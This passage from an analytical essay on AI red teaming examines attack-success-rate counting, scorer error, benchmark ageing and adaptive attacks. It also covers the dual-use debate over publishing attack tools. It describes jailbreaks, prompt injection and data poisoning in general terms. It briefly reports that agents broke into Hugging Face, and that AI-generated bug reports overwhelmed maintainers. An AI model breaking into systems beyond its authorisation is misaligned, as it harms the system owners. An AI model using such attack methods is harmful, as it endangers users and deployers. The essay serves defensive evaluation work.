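The paper reports an 85% attack success rate for Llama Scout. Of the 674 attacks, it classifies 401 as full successes, 20 as partial successes and 253 as refusals. Full and partial successes total 421, or 62.5%.

A different count in the same table does give 85%. The platform produced 573 "findings", and 573 ÷ 674 = 0.85. It grades each finding by severity, using a score from 0 to 1 for how fully the target complied, together with the type of harm:

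| Severity | Findings |
|---|---|
| Critical | 232 |
| High | 141 |
| Medium | 48 |
| Low | 152 |
| Total | 573 |

The critical, high and medium findings total 421, the same as the number of full and partial successes. The other 152 findings are low-severity, and the only other outcomes are the 253 refusals. Most likely, 152 refusals scored high enough to count as findings, and the headline rate counts every finding as a success.

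This is an inference, because the paper doesn't state its formula. The rate might count goals instead of attacks, since success on 58 of the 68 goals would also give 85%. The rates for the three attack methods are 96%, 100% and 100%. An overall rate can't be lower than all of its parts if they count the same thing, so the paper must use at least two ways of counting. Whatever the explanation, the paper's own count of outcomes shows that 85% is not the share of attacks that obtained forbidden content.

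All three authors work on red-teaming tools professionally, yet the discrepancy still appeared in the published paper. The agent's intended readers also include compliance officers and executives, who are less likely to add up the columns. A bank manager who saw "85%" and "risk level: critical" on a dashboard might reject a model that had refused more than a third of the attacks. If the platform counted a competing model's refusals differently, the manager could also choose the worse model.

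A severity grade of "critical" for malicious software means that the automated judge classified the target's response as compliant and that the platform ranks this type of harm as serious. The grade can be assigned without anyone running the program to see whether it works. According to the paper, automated judges can also report false or exaggerated findings, for instance by scoring a partly compliant answer with safety warnings as a full success.

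The remedy is human review. The platform keeps every prompt and reply, lets a person reclassify a finding, and then recalculates the totals. This makes results easier to interpret than the raw output files that older tools often produced. But at two minutes per attack, one person would need more than 22 hours to check the results of this three-hour test. The paper doesn't report whether anyone checked all of them.

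The reviewer's expertise is also hard to automate. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* reports that most red teamers employed by companies have limited proficiency in linguistic, sociocultural, historical, legal or ethical matters. In the Llama Scout test, the agent gave a top score to a job advertisement with gendered language. Deciding whether such an advertisement is illegal requires someone who knows employment law, and a second judge model can't be held responsible for the answer.

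Running tests has therefore become easier more quickly than interpreting their results has. The agent ran 7,727 trials without any code, but a reader still has to do arithmetic to work out what its main result counts. More automation could widen this gap, because each new test produces more replies that somebody ought to read. The bank may learn more from 50 attacks whose results its staff have read than from 674 that only a model has judged.

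### Permission, protection and duties to test

Red-teaming tools have done least to help testers get permission. Red teaming requires the owner's consent, and a rented chatbot has more than one owner. A bank that rents one can authorise its testers to attack the application, but the model belongs to the developer, whose terms of service may forbid attempts to get past its safeguards even if the bank consents.

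A developer that watches for misuse will see thousands of hostile prompts from one account, and it can't tell from the prompts alone whether they come from a criminal or from a tester with a toolkit. If it suspends an account that the bank's live chatbot also uses, customers lose the service. Mulla and colleagues recommend defences against automated attacks, such as rate limits and detection of automated probing, but these would also obstruct honest testers. The bank should get the developer's written permission first and run the tests from a separate account.

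Researchers who want to test a company's model independently may have no agreement with the company that permits it. Longpre and colleagues (2024), in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, argue that terms of service and account suspensions discourage research in the public interest. They ask AI developers to commit to a legal safe harbour, which would protect good-faith researchers from being sued by the developer, and a technical one, which would protect their accounts from suspension.

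A criminal could claim to be a researcher. To guard against this, Longpre and colleagues would have independent reviewers help decide who qualifies, and would protect only research that follows rules on disclosing vulnerabilities. This would make abuse harder, but reviewers could still make mistakes, and a slow review would restore some of the barrier. A developer's promise also covers only the developer, so it wouldn't stop a lawsuit from someone whose private data a test had exposed.

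The law can also require testing. Article 55 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" to conduct and document adversarial testing. The Act presumes a model carries such a risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Article 15 requires high-risk AI systems to be resilient to attack, with measures against data poisoning and adversarial examples where appropriate.

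Neither article would necessarily require the bank to test its own systems. Article 55 applies to the company that provides the model, not to a customer that only rents it. The Act's list of high-risk uses includes assessing people's creditworthiness but exempts detecting financial fraud, so that entry doesn't cover the fraud classifier.

A legal duty to test can overcome the reluctance that Kumar and colleagues found in 2020, when most organisations would not assign anyone to the work. But it doesn't give outsiders the right to test a model, and a provider can comply with Article 55 of the EU AI Act without showing its results to every customer. A customer that wants to see the results or run its own attacks on the model should ask for those rights in the contract.

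## What a test result shows about a system's security

Suppose the developer of the bank's chatbot does share its test results, including an attack success rate of 6%. What the bank can conclude depends on whether it wants to know if a flaw exists, how often an attack works, or if the chatbot is safe.

A single leaked code word shows that a chatbot can leak it. Chouldechova and colleagues call this kind of red teaming an "existence proof". Confirming the leak takes no statistics, only someone to read the reply. A success rate estimates how often similar attacks would succeed in future, so it depends on which attacks the testers chose, how often they tried each one and how well the scorer judged the replies. A certificate of safety would have to cover every attack in the threat model, including those nobody has tried, so no number of failed attacks can establish it. A mathematical proof can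 show that some changes to a payment won't fool the fraud classifier, but no such proof covers everything a customer might type to a chatbot.

### Attempts and goals

Researchers define the attack success rate (ASR) in two ways. Erez, Hofman and colleagues (2026), in *When Scanners Lie*, divide successful attempts by all attempts. If J(xᵢ, yᵢ) is 1 when the scorer counts reply yᵢ to attack xᵢ as a success, and 0 otherwise, the rate over N attempts is

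ASR per attempt = (1/N) · Σ J(xᵢ, yᵢ).

Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, count goals instead. A goal is one thing the attacker wants, such as an answer to a particular forbidden request. The attacker meets it if any of up to K attempts succeeds:

ASR per goal = goals met within K attempts ÷ all goals.

In the garak test, 12 of 200 replies leaked the code word, which is 6% per attempt. The testers could also treat each of the 20 requests as a goal with ten attempts, and count the goals that succeeded at least once. The rate would then be 10% if two requests produced all the leaks, and 60% if 12 requests produced one leak each.

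Making more attempts raises the success rate per goal even if the attack gets no better. If each attempt independently succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success in K attempts is 1 − (1 − p)ᴷ. For p = 1% and K = 100, this is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 63%, so an attacker who can try 100 times will probably succeed.

Real attempts are rarely independent, since an attacker can learn from each refusal and a bank can lock an account after ten suspicious messages. The chance of success also differs between goals. Suppose the average success rate per attempt is 10%. If every goal has a 10% chance, 50 independent attempts at each will achieve more than 99% of the goals. If one goal in ten always succeeds and the others never do, 50 attempts at each will achieve only 10%. Converting the success rate per attempt into the share of goals achieved therefore requires knowing how the successes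 are spread across goals.

Chouldechova and colleagues found a published comparison that mixed the two kinds of rate. The researchers who made it reported success rates of 89% for their own attack and 31% for an older one, but they allowed their own attack 392 replies per request and the older attack just one. An attack with a 1% chance of success per reply would succeed at least once in 392 replies 98% of the time.

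Repeating a harmful request can work nearly as well as some elaborate attacks. Chouldechova and colleagues sent unaltered harmful requests to a Llama 2 model 50 times each, with its output set to be highly random. For 83% of the requests, at least one reply counted as a success. The best attack on that model in another study scored 88%, although that study used a different scorer. Nguyen and colleagues tested Llama 2 with an ordinary randomness setting. None of their 50 unaltered requests succeeded in the main test, but half did when they collected 100 replies to each.

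The number of attempts allowed can even reverse the ranking of two attacks. In a test by Nguyen and colleagues on another model, one attack's success rate was 32 percentage points higher than a second's, but 50 points lower when the researchers limited both attacks to five replies per goal. They had also changed how the first attack searched, so the limit may not explain the whole reversal. Testers who report a success rate should therefore give the number of goals, the attempts allowed for each and the rule for stopping.

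### When no attack succeeds

Suppose the bank's testers make 300 attempts and the chatbot never leaks its code word. A chatbot that leaks 1% of the time would still pass this test about 5% of the time (0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 4.9%), so the testers can say with 95% confidence only that the true leak rate is no more than about 1%. This limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of attempts, so lowering it to 0.1% takes about 3,000 attempts without a leak.

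When none of n attempts succeed, the usual textbook formula for a confidence interval fails because it gives a range from 0% to 0%. *The Great Pretender* (2026) uses the Wilson interval instead, which stays valid when a rate is close to 0% or 100%. Its upper end in this case is z² ÷ (n + z²), where z = 1.96 for 95% confidence. With 300 attempts, this gives about 1.3%, which is a little higher than before because this interval divides the 5% risk of error between its two ends.

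A 1% failure rate is small for one customer but large for an attacker who can try 100 times. A chatbot that gave 300 safe replies in a test could still have this failure rate, which would give such an attacker a 63% chance of succeeding at least once.

The limit also applies only to attacks like those in the test. If the testers sent 20 requests 15 times each, they learned a lot about those 20 and much less about any other request. A confidence interval accounts for chance variation in the sample, but not for attacks the testers never thought of.

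### When the scorer is wrong

Suppose the true success rate of attacks is 5%, and the scorer catches 90% of the successes but wrongly flags 10% of the failures. In 1,000 attempts, 50 succeed and 950 fail. The scorer flags 45 of the successes and 95 of the failures, so the testers report 140 successes, or 14%. Fewer than a third of the flagged attempts are real successes.

Chouldechova and colleagues give the general formula. If α is the true rate, TPR the share of successes the scorer catches and FPR the share of failures it wrongly flags, the expected result is

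reported rate = TPR · α + FPR · (1 − α).

When attacks rarely succeed, most replies are failures, so even a modest false positive rate can produce more false successes than real ones. When the true attack success rate is low, even a scorer with high overall accuracy can report a rate nearly three times as high.

Testers who know the scorer's error rates can work backwards. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) gives a correction equivalent to

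α = (reported rate − FPR) ÷ (TPR − FPR).

Here it gives (0.14 − 0.10) ÷ (0.90 − 0.10) = 5%, the true rate. In practice, the testers have to estimate the scorer's error rates from replies that people have labelled, and small changes in those estimates change the result considerably. If they estimated the FPR at 8%, they would calculate a true rate of 7.3%, and at 12% they would calculate 2.6%.

Scoring errors inflate results more when testers make several attempts at each goal and count the goal as achieved if any attempt is flagged as a success. If no attack succeeds but the scorer wrongly flags 10% of replies, and its mistakes are independent, ten attempts per goal will produce at least one false success for about 65% of the goals. An attack that generates many replies can therefore look powerful mainly because more replies lead to more scoring errors.

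A comparison between systems can be unfair even when the same scorer judges all of them. In one example from Chouldechova and colleagues, attacks succeed against two chatbots exactly half the time, and the scorer judges about 80% of each chatbot's replies correctly. The reported success rates are still 46% and 60%, because the scorer misses more successes on the first chatbot and raises more false alarms on the second. A bank choosing between them could wrongly conclude that the first is safer.

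### What studies of scanners and scorers found

In an early comparison, *Insights and Current Gaps in Open-Source LLM Vulnerability Scanners* (2024), Brokman, Hofman and colleagues at Fujitsu ran garak, PyRIT, Giskard and CyberSecEval against four language models with about 5,000 prompts. They labelled more than 1,000 replies by hand to check the tools' scorers. In the worst case, garak's scorers were wrong about 37% of the successful attacks.

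The scanners also produced different results for the same model. The reported success rates for jailbreaks against GPT-4o were 55% with garak, 49% with CyberSecEval, 9% with PyRIT and 8% with Giskard. Each tool sent different attacks, so scorer error can't be the only reason for the gap. An auditor could learn very little from one of these rates without knowing which scanner produced it.

Brokman and colleagues rated PyRIT's scorers the most reliable, but some of the error margins they report look wrong. One is 0.1% for a set of 20 conversations, where a single mistake would be 5%. All four tools have also changed since 2024. The study is therefore stronger evidence that scorers need checking than that one scanner is better than another.

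Erez and colleagues, also at Fujitsu, ran 25 of garak's attack categories against three models and collected about 23,000 replies. They scored each reply twice, once with garak's own detectors, most of which match words or patterns, and once with a language model. The two methods disagreed on more than 5% of replies in 22 of the 25 categories, and on more than half in six. In the "Misleading" category, they disagreed on 97% of replies.

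To find out which scorer was right, Erez and colleagues used another language model as a referee. The referee agreed with the judge model on 89% of the replies in those 22 categories and with garak's detectors on 72%, although the detectors did better in four categories. Switching every category to the judge model added about $5 to a scan that cost roughly $14. Switching only the few categories where it would help most raised agreement to about 82% for an extra 15 cents.

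This design probably makes the judge model look more accurate than it is, because the judge and the referee are both language models and may make the same mistakes. Erez and colleagues checked the referee against 200 human labels, and it agreed with 93% of them. But all the labels came from the paper's first author, so the check doesn't show whether other people would have judged the replies the same way.

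Nguyen and colleagues tested eight attacks on three small open models and scored the replies in three ways. A keyword scorer counted any reply without a listed refusal phrase as a success. A trained classifier rated how risky each reply was, and a language model judged whether the reply was a specific and convincing answer. The table gives average success rates per goal across the three models.

| Attack | Keywords | Trained classifier | Language model |
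|---|---|---|---|
| Translation into less common languages | 96.0% | 62.7% | 2.7% |
| Fictional scenario | 66.0% | 0% | 37.3% |
| Persuasion | 62.0% | 6.7% | 52.7% |
| Average of all eight attacks | 68.3% | 20.0% | 26.8% |

Translation was the most effective of the eight attacks according to the first two scorers and the least effective according to the third. When Nguyen and colleagues read the final replies from one model, they found that 31 of 50 only translated the request back into English. The keyword scorer counted these replies as successful attacks because they contained no refusal, but they didn't give the attacker anything useful. Neither of the other two scorers was consistently stricter than the other. Without human labels for all the replies, the experiment can't show which of the two was more accurate.

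*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) provides the largest set of human labels. It compared four judge models with people's verdicts on 6,642 replies from four open models under five kinds of attack. On a set with equal numbers of harmful and harmless replies, many judges did little better than the 50% expected from guessing. One judge correctly classified only 45% of one model's replies to unaltered requests.

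These alarming results come from a difficult sample. To save labour, the team labelled only replies that another automated judge had flagged as harmful. This left out plain refusals, which are common and easy to recognise, so the four judges would probably score better on all of a chatbot's replies. It also meant the team could not measure how many harmful replies the filtering judge had missed.

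The paper describes the labelled set as 78% harmful and 22% harmless, but counts 1,437 harmful replies and 5,205 harmless ones. The percentages are evidently swapped. If the counts are right, only about one in five of the replies the first judge flagged was harmful.

One attack in *A Coin Flip for Safety* sends up to 10,000 variations of a request and keeps any reply that a judge flags. In the paper's main example, this attack had the highest reported success rate but the lowest after correcting for false alarms. Using a panel of judges didn't solve the problem, because for some kinds of request the judges were almost unanimous and wrong. The paper recommends collecting several flagged replies for each goal instead of stopping at the first.

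The 89% from Erez and colleagues and the near-chance results in *A Coin Flip for Safety* conflict less than they seem to. The first study included easy replies and used a language model as the standard, while the second used human labels on replies that had already fooled a judge or been flagged by one. Neither result carries over to the bank's chatbot. Its testers need to label a random sample of their own replies, including some that the scorer passed, separately for each model they compare.

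### Fixed benchmarks and how they age

HarmBench removes one source of disagreement by supplying a common set of harmful requests and a standard judge. *A Coin Flip for Safety* drew its requests from HarmBench's 400, partly so that others could compare the results with earlier work.

AgentDojo, which Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues released in 2024, tests agents on 97 ordinary tasks in settings such as email, travel and banking, and on 629 security tests in which planted text is meant to divert the agent. The software checks what the agent did, such as whether it sent money to the wrong account, so it relies less on a judge's reading of the reply. It also records whether the agent completed the user's task, because an agent that refused to do anything would get a perfect security score.

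A benchmark can give a misleading picture of a system's security if it counts harmless requests as harmful. Chouldechova and colleagues examined a collection of 160 supposedly harmful requests and found that many were harmless, including one for tips on using adult dating apps. Of the ten requests about political activities, they judged that answering would clearly violate the relevant policy in one case, be borderline in seven and be acceptable in two. A model that answered all ten would appear dangerous, while one that refused them all would appear safe despite being less useful.

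Benchmarks also become less reliable over time as their test cases end up in training data, or as developers train models on close imitations. A model's score then improves even if it has learned to recognise only the wording of the tests and not the kind of request they represent.

Wang and colleagues report a pattern that fits this explanation. In their tests, fixed, template-based attacks often succeeded less than 20% of the time against the strongest models, while some attacks that adapted to the model's replies succeeded more than 90% of the time, even against advanced models. They conclude that safety training has overfitted to fixed templates. The gap may also arise because adaptive attacks usually get more attempts. A fairer test of overfitting would compare old public requests with new ones of the same kind, under the same limit on attempts.

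An old benchmark can still reveal a weak model, because a chatbot that fails well-known tests will probably fail against anyone who looks them up. But a good score on it becomes less informative every year. The bank could keep a private set of tests that no developer has seen and replace some of them regularly, although this makes scores harder to compare from year to year.

### Attacks fitted to the defence

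In adaptive testing, the tester studies the defence and designs an attack for it. Suppose the bank installs a filter that blocks invoices containing suspicious instructions. A fixed test sends the filter a saved collection of malicious invoices. An adaptive tester finds out what the filter looks for and tries to write a malicious invoice that the filter won't block, as a determined criminal would.

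In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues tested 12 published defences for language models. The original papers had reported near-zero attack success rates for most of these defences, but adaptive attacks got past most of them more than 90% of the time. Adaptive attacks had similarly defeated defences for image classifiers.

A low attack success rate on a fixed test is therefore weak evidence that the system can resist an attacker who knows how the defence works. It may still be reasonable evidence that the system can resist a casual attacker who copies prompts from a website. The bank should state which attacker it worries about, because a filter that stops only the casual attacker could be worth having to prevent rude poems but inadequate to protect payments.

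Adaptive tests complement benchmarks but don't replace them. They take skilled people and a lot of time, and two teams may get different results because one is better at finding attacks. A successful attack proves that the defence can fail, but if no attack succeeds, the defence may be strong or the team may have missed something. Results are also harder to compare across systems, because each system faces different attacks.

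### What automation misses

*Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* draws on more than 80 operations by Microsoft's red team. It recommends automation to broaden testing but argues that people remain essential. A language model may be able to recognise hate speech, for example, but it judges replies about medicine or cybersecurity less reliably, so those need an expert. Testers also need to know the language and culture of a product's users, because most safety tests are in English and a phrase that is harmless in one country can be offensive in another.

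Some failures depend on how a reply would affect a person. In one operation, the team examined how a chatbot responded to users in distress. An automated scorer can check whether a reply contains a helpline number, but a person has to judge whether the whole conversation would help or harm someone. If no established benchmark exists for such a harm, a person also has to decide what counts as failure before anyone can automate the test.

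Other weaknesses lie outside the model. Microsoft's team found that a video-processing application used an outdated component with a well-known security flaw, which could have given an intruder wider access to the system. Testing the model's refusals with hostile prompts would not have revealed this flaw. The team also advises testers to start from what a system can do and where people will use it, because the same model poses different risks in a writing assistant than in a system that handles medical records.

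Sinha and colleagues point out that components that are secure on their own can be vulnerable in combination, and that engineers can build a secure system from insecure components if they add the right controls. The success rate for the bank's model therefore doesn't give the success rate for its agent. A model that follows planted instructions 20% of the time may cause no losses if customers must confirm each dispute on a separate screen, while one that follows them only 1% of the time may cause serious losses if it can move money unsupervised.

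Microsoft's lessons come from experience with its own products, and it didn't compare teams that used automation with teams that didn't. The lessons are still useful examples because each shows a kind of failure that a success rate can leave out.

### The charge of "security theater"

In 2024, Feffer and colleagues criticized AI red teaming as security theater, a measure that reassures people without making them much safer. Their criticism starts from how loosely the term is used. If "red teaming" can mean almost any test, a developer can claim to have done it without saying what the testers attacked, how long they had or what would have counted as failure. The developer usually also decides which results to publish. A regulator or customer who hears that a model "has been red-teamed" may then assume a level of safety that nobody has shown.

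The errors described above strengthen the charge. A percentage can change severalfold with the scorer or the number of attempts, even though it looks more rigorous than an anecdote. Even specialists can publish a rate that readers will misinterpret, as the 85% headline for Llama Scout shows.

None of the exercises that Feffer and colleagues surveyed stopped a model's release, but this supports the charge less than it may seem to. A test is still useful if the developer fixes the problems it finds before releasing the model. The finding is more worrying if nobody outside the company can tell which problems the developer fixed.

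The main reply is that a test can be useful without finding everything. The bank can save a copy of the dishonest merchant's invoice and use it after each update to check that a repair still works, even if it doesn't know about every other attack. Sinha and colleagues want to borrow from cybersecurity partly to make tests repeatable, but they accept much of the criticism. They say that AI red teaming currently lacks formal procedures and realistic imitation of adversaries.

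Repeating a test also removes some of the scorer's bias, provided its error rates stay the same. With the scorer from the earlier example, a rise in the true rate from 5% to 10% would appear as a rise from 14% to 18%, which overstates both rates but shows the right direction. In 300 attempts, however, the scorer would flag about 42 replies before the update and 54 after it, a difference that chance alone could easily produce. The bank would need more attempts or a better scorer to detect that its chatbot had become twice as vulnerable. It is much easier to check for one known flaw that has a clear sign of failure, such as a dispute over the wrong payment.

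The reply holds for known flaws and regressions, but it doesn't justify calling a system safe because it passed a test. Feffer and colleagues object mainly to that claim, so the two sides disagree less about the value of testing than about what developers may claim afterwards. A bank can guard against security theater by writing down, before the test, which results would delay its chatbot's release. If no result would delay it, the test can't affect the release decision.

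## The argument that published attack tools help defenders and attackers alike

A bank can use a free toolkit to learn how its chatbot leaks secrets, but people who want to rob the bank can use it too. Most makers of such toolkits acknowledge this dual use and publish anyway. *AVISE* (2026), which presents a framework for testing the security of AI systems, gives the usual defence that if researchers stopped publishing red-teaming tools, security would stagnate and only malicious actors would have sophisticated ones. *Incalmo* (2025), about a program that attacks computer networks, claims that dual-use security technologies often benefit defenders more than attackers. It counts adversarial machine learning among them, because the same techniques can help train better models or trick existing ones.

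Written out in full, the argument has four premises:

1. An attack tool works equally well for anyone with the same access to the target.
2. Publishing a tool gives attackers something they did not have.
3. Defenders gain more than attackers, because they can repair what they find.
4. Keeping the tools secret would cost more security than it saved.

Published attack tools are as useful to attackers as to defenders, and attackers gain from their release. Supporters of publication argue that it helps defenders fix vulnerabilities and that secrecy also does harm.

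### Equal tools, unequal access

HopSkipJump sends the same kinds of queries whoever runs it, but owners usually have better access to a model than attackers do. A bank that built its own fraud classifier can calculate the gradient directly, test a copy as often as it likes, and read the training data, source code and logs. A fraud ring would have to attempt about 235 real payments to repeat the earlier black-box test on one payment.

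Defenders lose much of this advantage when a model's parameters are public, because anyone who downloads the model has white-box access and can practise attacks on it unnoticed. Some attacks transfer between models, so this practice can also help attackers against closed systems. A bank that rents the model behind its chatbot lacks white-box access too, but it still controls the system prompt, the tools and the logs.

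Attackers also have an easier job, because the bank's testers need permission and have to look for every serious weakness, while a thief needs only one. So the premise is true as stated, but it is little help in understanding real contests, in which the two sides rarely have equal access or equal tasks.

### What a ready-made tool adds

Many researchers doubt that publication gives attackers anything new. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025), a thesis that includes a jailbreak benchmark, points out that the code for most jailbreaking attacks is open source, so malicious users already have the means. Marc Maiffret made a similar defence in 2001, after critics blamed his security company, eEye, for publicising the flaw that the Code Red worm exploited. He told NewsFactor's *Full Disclosure* that hackers were "basically using the same tools we use".

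An attacker who knows that an attack exists may still be unable to carry it out. Shevlane and Dafoe (2020) make this distinction in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, which they wrote after a dispute over GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI at first released only partially for fear that people would use it to mass-produce fake news. They consider whether attackers would have obtained the knowledge without the publication ("counterfactual possession") and whether attackers can understand and apply it ("absorption and application capacity"). Publication makes the most difference to people in a "Goldilocks zone", who are capable enough to use the knowledge but not to discover it themselves.

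Which attackers and defenders benefit depends on what the researchers publish. A new insight helps experts who had almost reached it. Code mainly helps people with less skill, since experts could write it from the paper. Trained parameters help people who can't afford the training.

An expert criminal who reads research papers probably gains little from garak. Katie Moussouris, who helped model the market for undisclosed software flaws, told Threatpost in *Zero-Day Market Economics Favor Incentives for Defensive Tools* that the best offensive bug hunters don't use tools. Someone who can install a program but couldn't implement an attack from a paper gains much more. Each improvement that makes a toolkit easier for a bank's product manager to use also lets more people attack with it, and an agent that writes its own scripts extends this to people who can only describe what they want.

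Packaged attack tools save time even for skilled people. In Linux Magazine's *How hacking got easy*, a security columnist wrote that he would once have tried to write an exploit (code that takes advantage of a flaw) or traded a favour for one, but by then he was willing to wait a few days or weeks for somebody to publish it in an easy-to-use form.

A tool can also become more powerful after its release. Happe, Cito and Wachter (2026), in *The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security*, point out that users of an autonomous hacking agent can replace its language model with a newer one without the toolmaker's help or consent. The makers of cochise, one such prototype, reported that newer models had raised its success rate 16- to 25-fold. PyRIT's users can replace its attacking model too, so a judgement that a toolkit is too weak to be dangerous may soon be out of date.

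Some researchers reason that another group would soon publish the same work. Shevlane and Dafoe would have researchers set this aside and ask what decision they would want the whole field to make. If every group publishes because it expects the others to, the work gets published without anyone having decided that the result is good. Shevlane and Dafoe would also disregard the excuse that a publication adds only a little to the existing literature. Their position is less convincing for attacks that have been online for years, because a maintainer who adds one to a toolkit can't make the paper secret again and decides only whether to make the attack easier to use.

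### Full disclosure and Metasploit

Security researchers had this argument about ordinary software long before they had it about AI. Supporters of full disclosure want researchers to publish flaws, sometimes with working exploit code, so that companies have to act. Under responsible disclosure, the researcher warns the company privately and publishes after the company has had time to prepare a patch.

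Metasploit, a free collection of ready-made exploits, became the main example in this argument. HD Moore, who ran a penetration-testing team, created it in about 2003 to replace the team's in-house exploits with one consistent tool. Nearly ten years later, TechTarget's *Metasploit Review* reported about 65,000 installer downloads in a typical month. For the review, TechTarget asked security specialists whether the tool had made anyone safer.

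HD Moore said that Metasploit levelled the playing field, and that nearly all its recent exploits for browsers and similar programs had come from live attacks. Pete Lindstrom, a research director, granted that an organisation could use Metasploit to lower its own risk but argued that the tool raised everyone's combined risk, because attackers could strike before most organisations had patched. Joshua Corman proposed "HD Moore's Law": "Casual attacker power grows at the rate of Metasploit." Marcus Ranum had once been sure that the tool increased risk, but he came to think that easier attacks also pressed owners to strengthen their systems. He didn't believe anyone knew enough to calculate the net effect.

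In 2003, the SQL Slammer worm hit 75,000 systems using an exploit based largely on code that David Litchfield had presented at a conference, although a patch was available. This changed his view of disclosure, but he still defended Metasploit, arguing that without it criminals would write their own tools and leave the "good guys unarmed".

In the summer of 2008, a few people in this debate tried to use data. Metasploit had released an attack module for a serious flaw in DNS, the internet's system for looking up addresses. In the comments on Securosis' *A Question*, a reader named Andrew wrote that the share of vulnerable DNS servers had fallen from two-thirds to one-third within weeks, but that patching had not sped up after the module came out. If he was right, the release had not prompted defenders to act. He also cited his study of an earlier flaw, in which hostile scans had risen a thousandfold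 after a Metasploit module appeared.

Another reader, Ivan, replied that an advisory and separate attack code had come out two or three days before that earlier module, so any of the three could have caused the rise. He also objected that a scan isn't necessarily an attack. Andrew accepted that the earlier publications might have contributed. The blog's host thought a module was more dangerous than ordinary demonstration code, because loading one usually takes far less time than patching a working system. But he admitted that none of them had the data to speak for administrators.

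Later writing has not settled the question. Cyentia's *I once called vuln researchers NVPs are they MVPs instead* describes both earlier detection and earlier exploitation as plausible results of releasing exploit code before a patch, and asks readers for data to test both possibilities.

### Finding a flaw and repairing it

Shevlane and Dafoe think disclosing ordinary software flaws often does help defence, for reasons that may not hold elsewhere. Programmers can usually write a patch within weeks, which removes the flaw completely and is delivered by automatic updates. By contrast, a researcher in 2003 published a way to work out a building's master key from an ordinary key. The only complete remedy was to replace the locks, one building at a time.

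Shevlane and Dafoe consider much AI misuse closer to a flaw in a physical lock, which is hard to fix, than to a software bug, which is easier to patch. For example, criminals have used artificial speech to imitate a chief executive on the telephone, and no software patch can change people's habit of trusting a familiar voice. Shevlane and Dafoe therefore argue, tentatively, that publishing AI research would reduce security in a significant fraction of cases.

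Shevlane and Dafoe's argument concerns people who use AI to do harm, whereas ART and garak attack AI systems themselves. They consider digital systems the easiest to patch, and the bank's chatbot is a digital system under the bank's control. But they also ask whether a weakness is fundamental to the system, and so far adversarial examples and prompt injection appear to be fundamental. Vassilev and colleagues cite a theoretical result that if a model has any probability of an unwanted behaviour, some prompt can trigger it, so training that only makes the behaviour rarer leaves the model open to attack. When a jailbreak produces a phishing email, the harm also falls on people outside the system, so the comparison with the locks applies again.

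Repairs can fail in ordinary software too. In *Does AI Help Cyber Attackers or Defenders?*, Heldt, Turk and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents the same flaws to exploit and to repair in five software environments whose details were not public. The agents scored higher for repair than for attack in two environments and lower in three, though the scores measure different things because a repair also had to keep the program working. In a separate test, the researchers examined 524 intervals during which a defence had stopped the original exploit, and another exploit succeeded in 92 of them (about 18%). Some of these intervals covered unfinished repairs, and many came from the same sessions, so 18% isn't the failure rate of finished patches. The test does show that stopping a reported attack may leave the underlying flaw open.

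People may also find flaws faster than anyone can fix them. According to *SoK* (2026), a survey of language models in vulnerability research, most flaws reported in bulk remain unfixed. Even well-meant use of such tools can burden defenders. Happe and colleagues recount that AI-generated reports overwhelmed the maintainers of cURL, a widely used networking program, and that the share of valid reports fell from about 15% to 5% in 2025. The reports later improved, but the maintainers then had to spend hours a day on good ones.

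However, an owner can limit the damage from a flaw without fixing the model. The bank can stop the chatbot from opening disputes on its own, add a confirmation screen, suspend a suspicious account or postpone the release. None of these steps requires solving prompt injection, and attackers have nothing equivalent. Vassilev and colleagues likewise argue that adversarial testing is worthwhile despite the theoretical limits, because it can make a successful attack require more skill or patience than would-be attackers have.

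A sounder premise is therefore that defenders can reduce the harm from what they find. It holds best for systems that one owner runs centrally. The developer of an open-weight model can publish a safer version but can't change the copies people have already downloaded.

### Poisoning tools made for artists

Vassilev and colleagues describe open-source data-poisoning tools that were made to help artists protect the copyright of their work. The artist slightly alters a picture before posting it, and an image model that trains on enough such pictures learns to draw the wrong things. This discourages developers from copying pictures without permission. Vassilev and colleagues warn, without reporting an actual attack, that the tools also increase the risk of large-scale attacks on image training data and may do harm if malicious people use them.

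A saboteur could use the same program against a developer who had paid for every picture. Neither the saboteur nor the artist needs special access, since developers collect training images from the public web. A model's owner usually has better access than an attacker, but that helps little here because, as Vassilev and colleagues note, no single organisation controls all the data behind most large models.

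In this example, "defender" could also describe either side. The artist defends a copyright by attacking a model, and may see the developer, who is the victim in NIST's taxonomy, as the wrongdoer. Whether publication helped defence therefore depends on whose interests are being protected. If the developer installs a filter that detects and discards poisoned pictures, the model is safe and the artist gets what they wanted. But if the filter cleans the pictures and the developer trains on them anyway, the cleaning that stops a saboteur also removes the artist's protection.

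### The price of secrecy

Secret tools can leak. ISACA's *Exposing the Fallacies of Security by Obscurity* describes how attacks rose after a group called the Shadow Brokers released a collection of secret exploits. WannaCry, ransomware that used two of them, reportedly infected 240,000 machines on its first day. Opponents of secrecy can cite this case to argue that secrecy failed to keep the exploits from criminals, while opponents of publication can point out that attacks rose when the exploits became public.

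Restrictions can also obstruct honest work. In 2013, the Wassenaar Arrangement, an international agreement on arms exports, added intrusion software to its controls. Happe and colleagues report that researchers and major companies objected because the rules hindered bug bounties and sharing information about flaws across borders. The United States declined to implement the rules as written, and the arrangement's members later narrowed them. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face used an open-weight model to investigate because cybersecurity safeguards blocked the Anthropic model it preferred from doing the work.

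These cases count against total secrecy, but publishers don't have to release everything to everyone at once. They can describe an attack without releasing code, or give the code to defenders first. JKU's *Disclosing Proof-of-Concept (PoC) Exploits for Vulnerabilities* opposes keeping the details of a flaw secret, because that mostly helps advanced attackers, but treats releasing a working exploit as a separate question with arguments on both sides. In the Securosis discussion, Andrew recalled a senior security manager at an investment bank who didn't want exploits made public but needed ways to assess the bank's own weaknesses. Even Mozilla, which says in *0DIN is open-sourcing AI security and the hard-earned knowledge behind it* that locking tools away would leave the internet weaker, reserves nearly 500 newer probes for paying customers.

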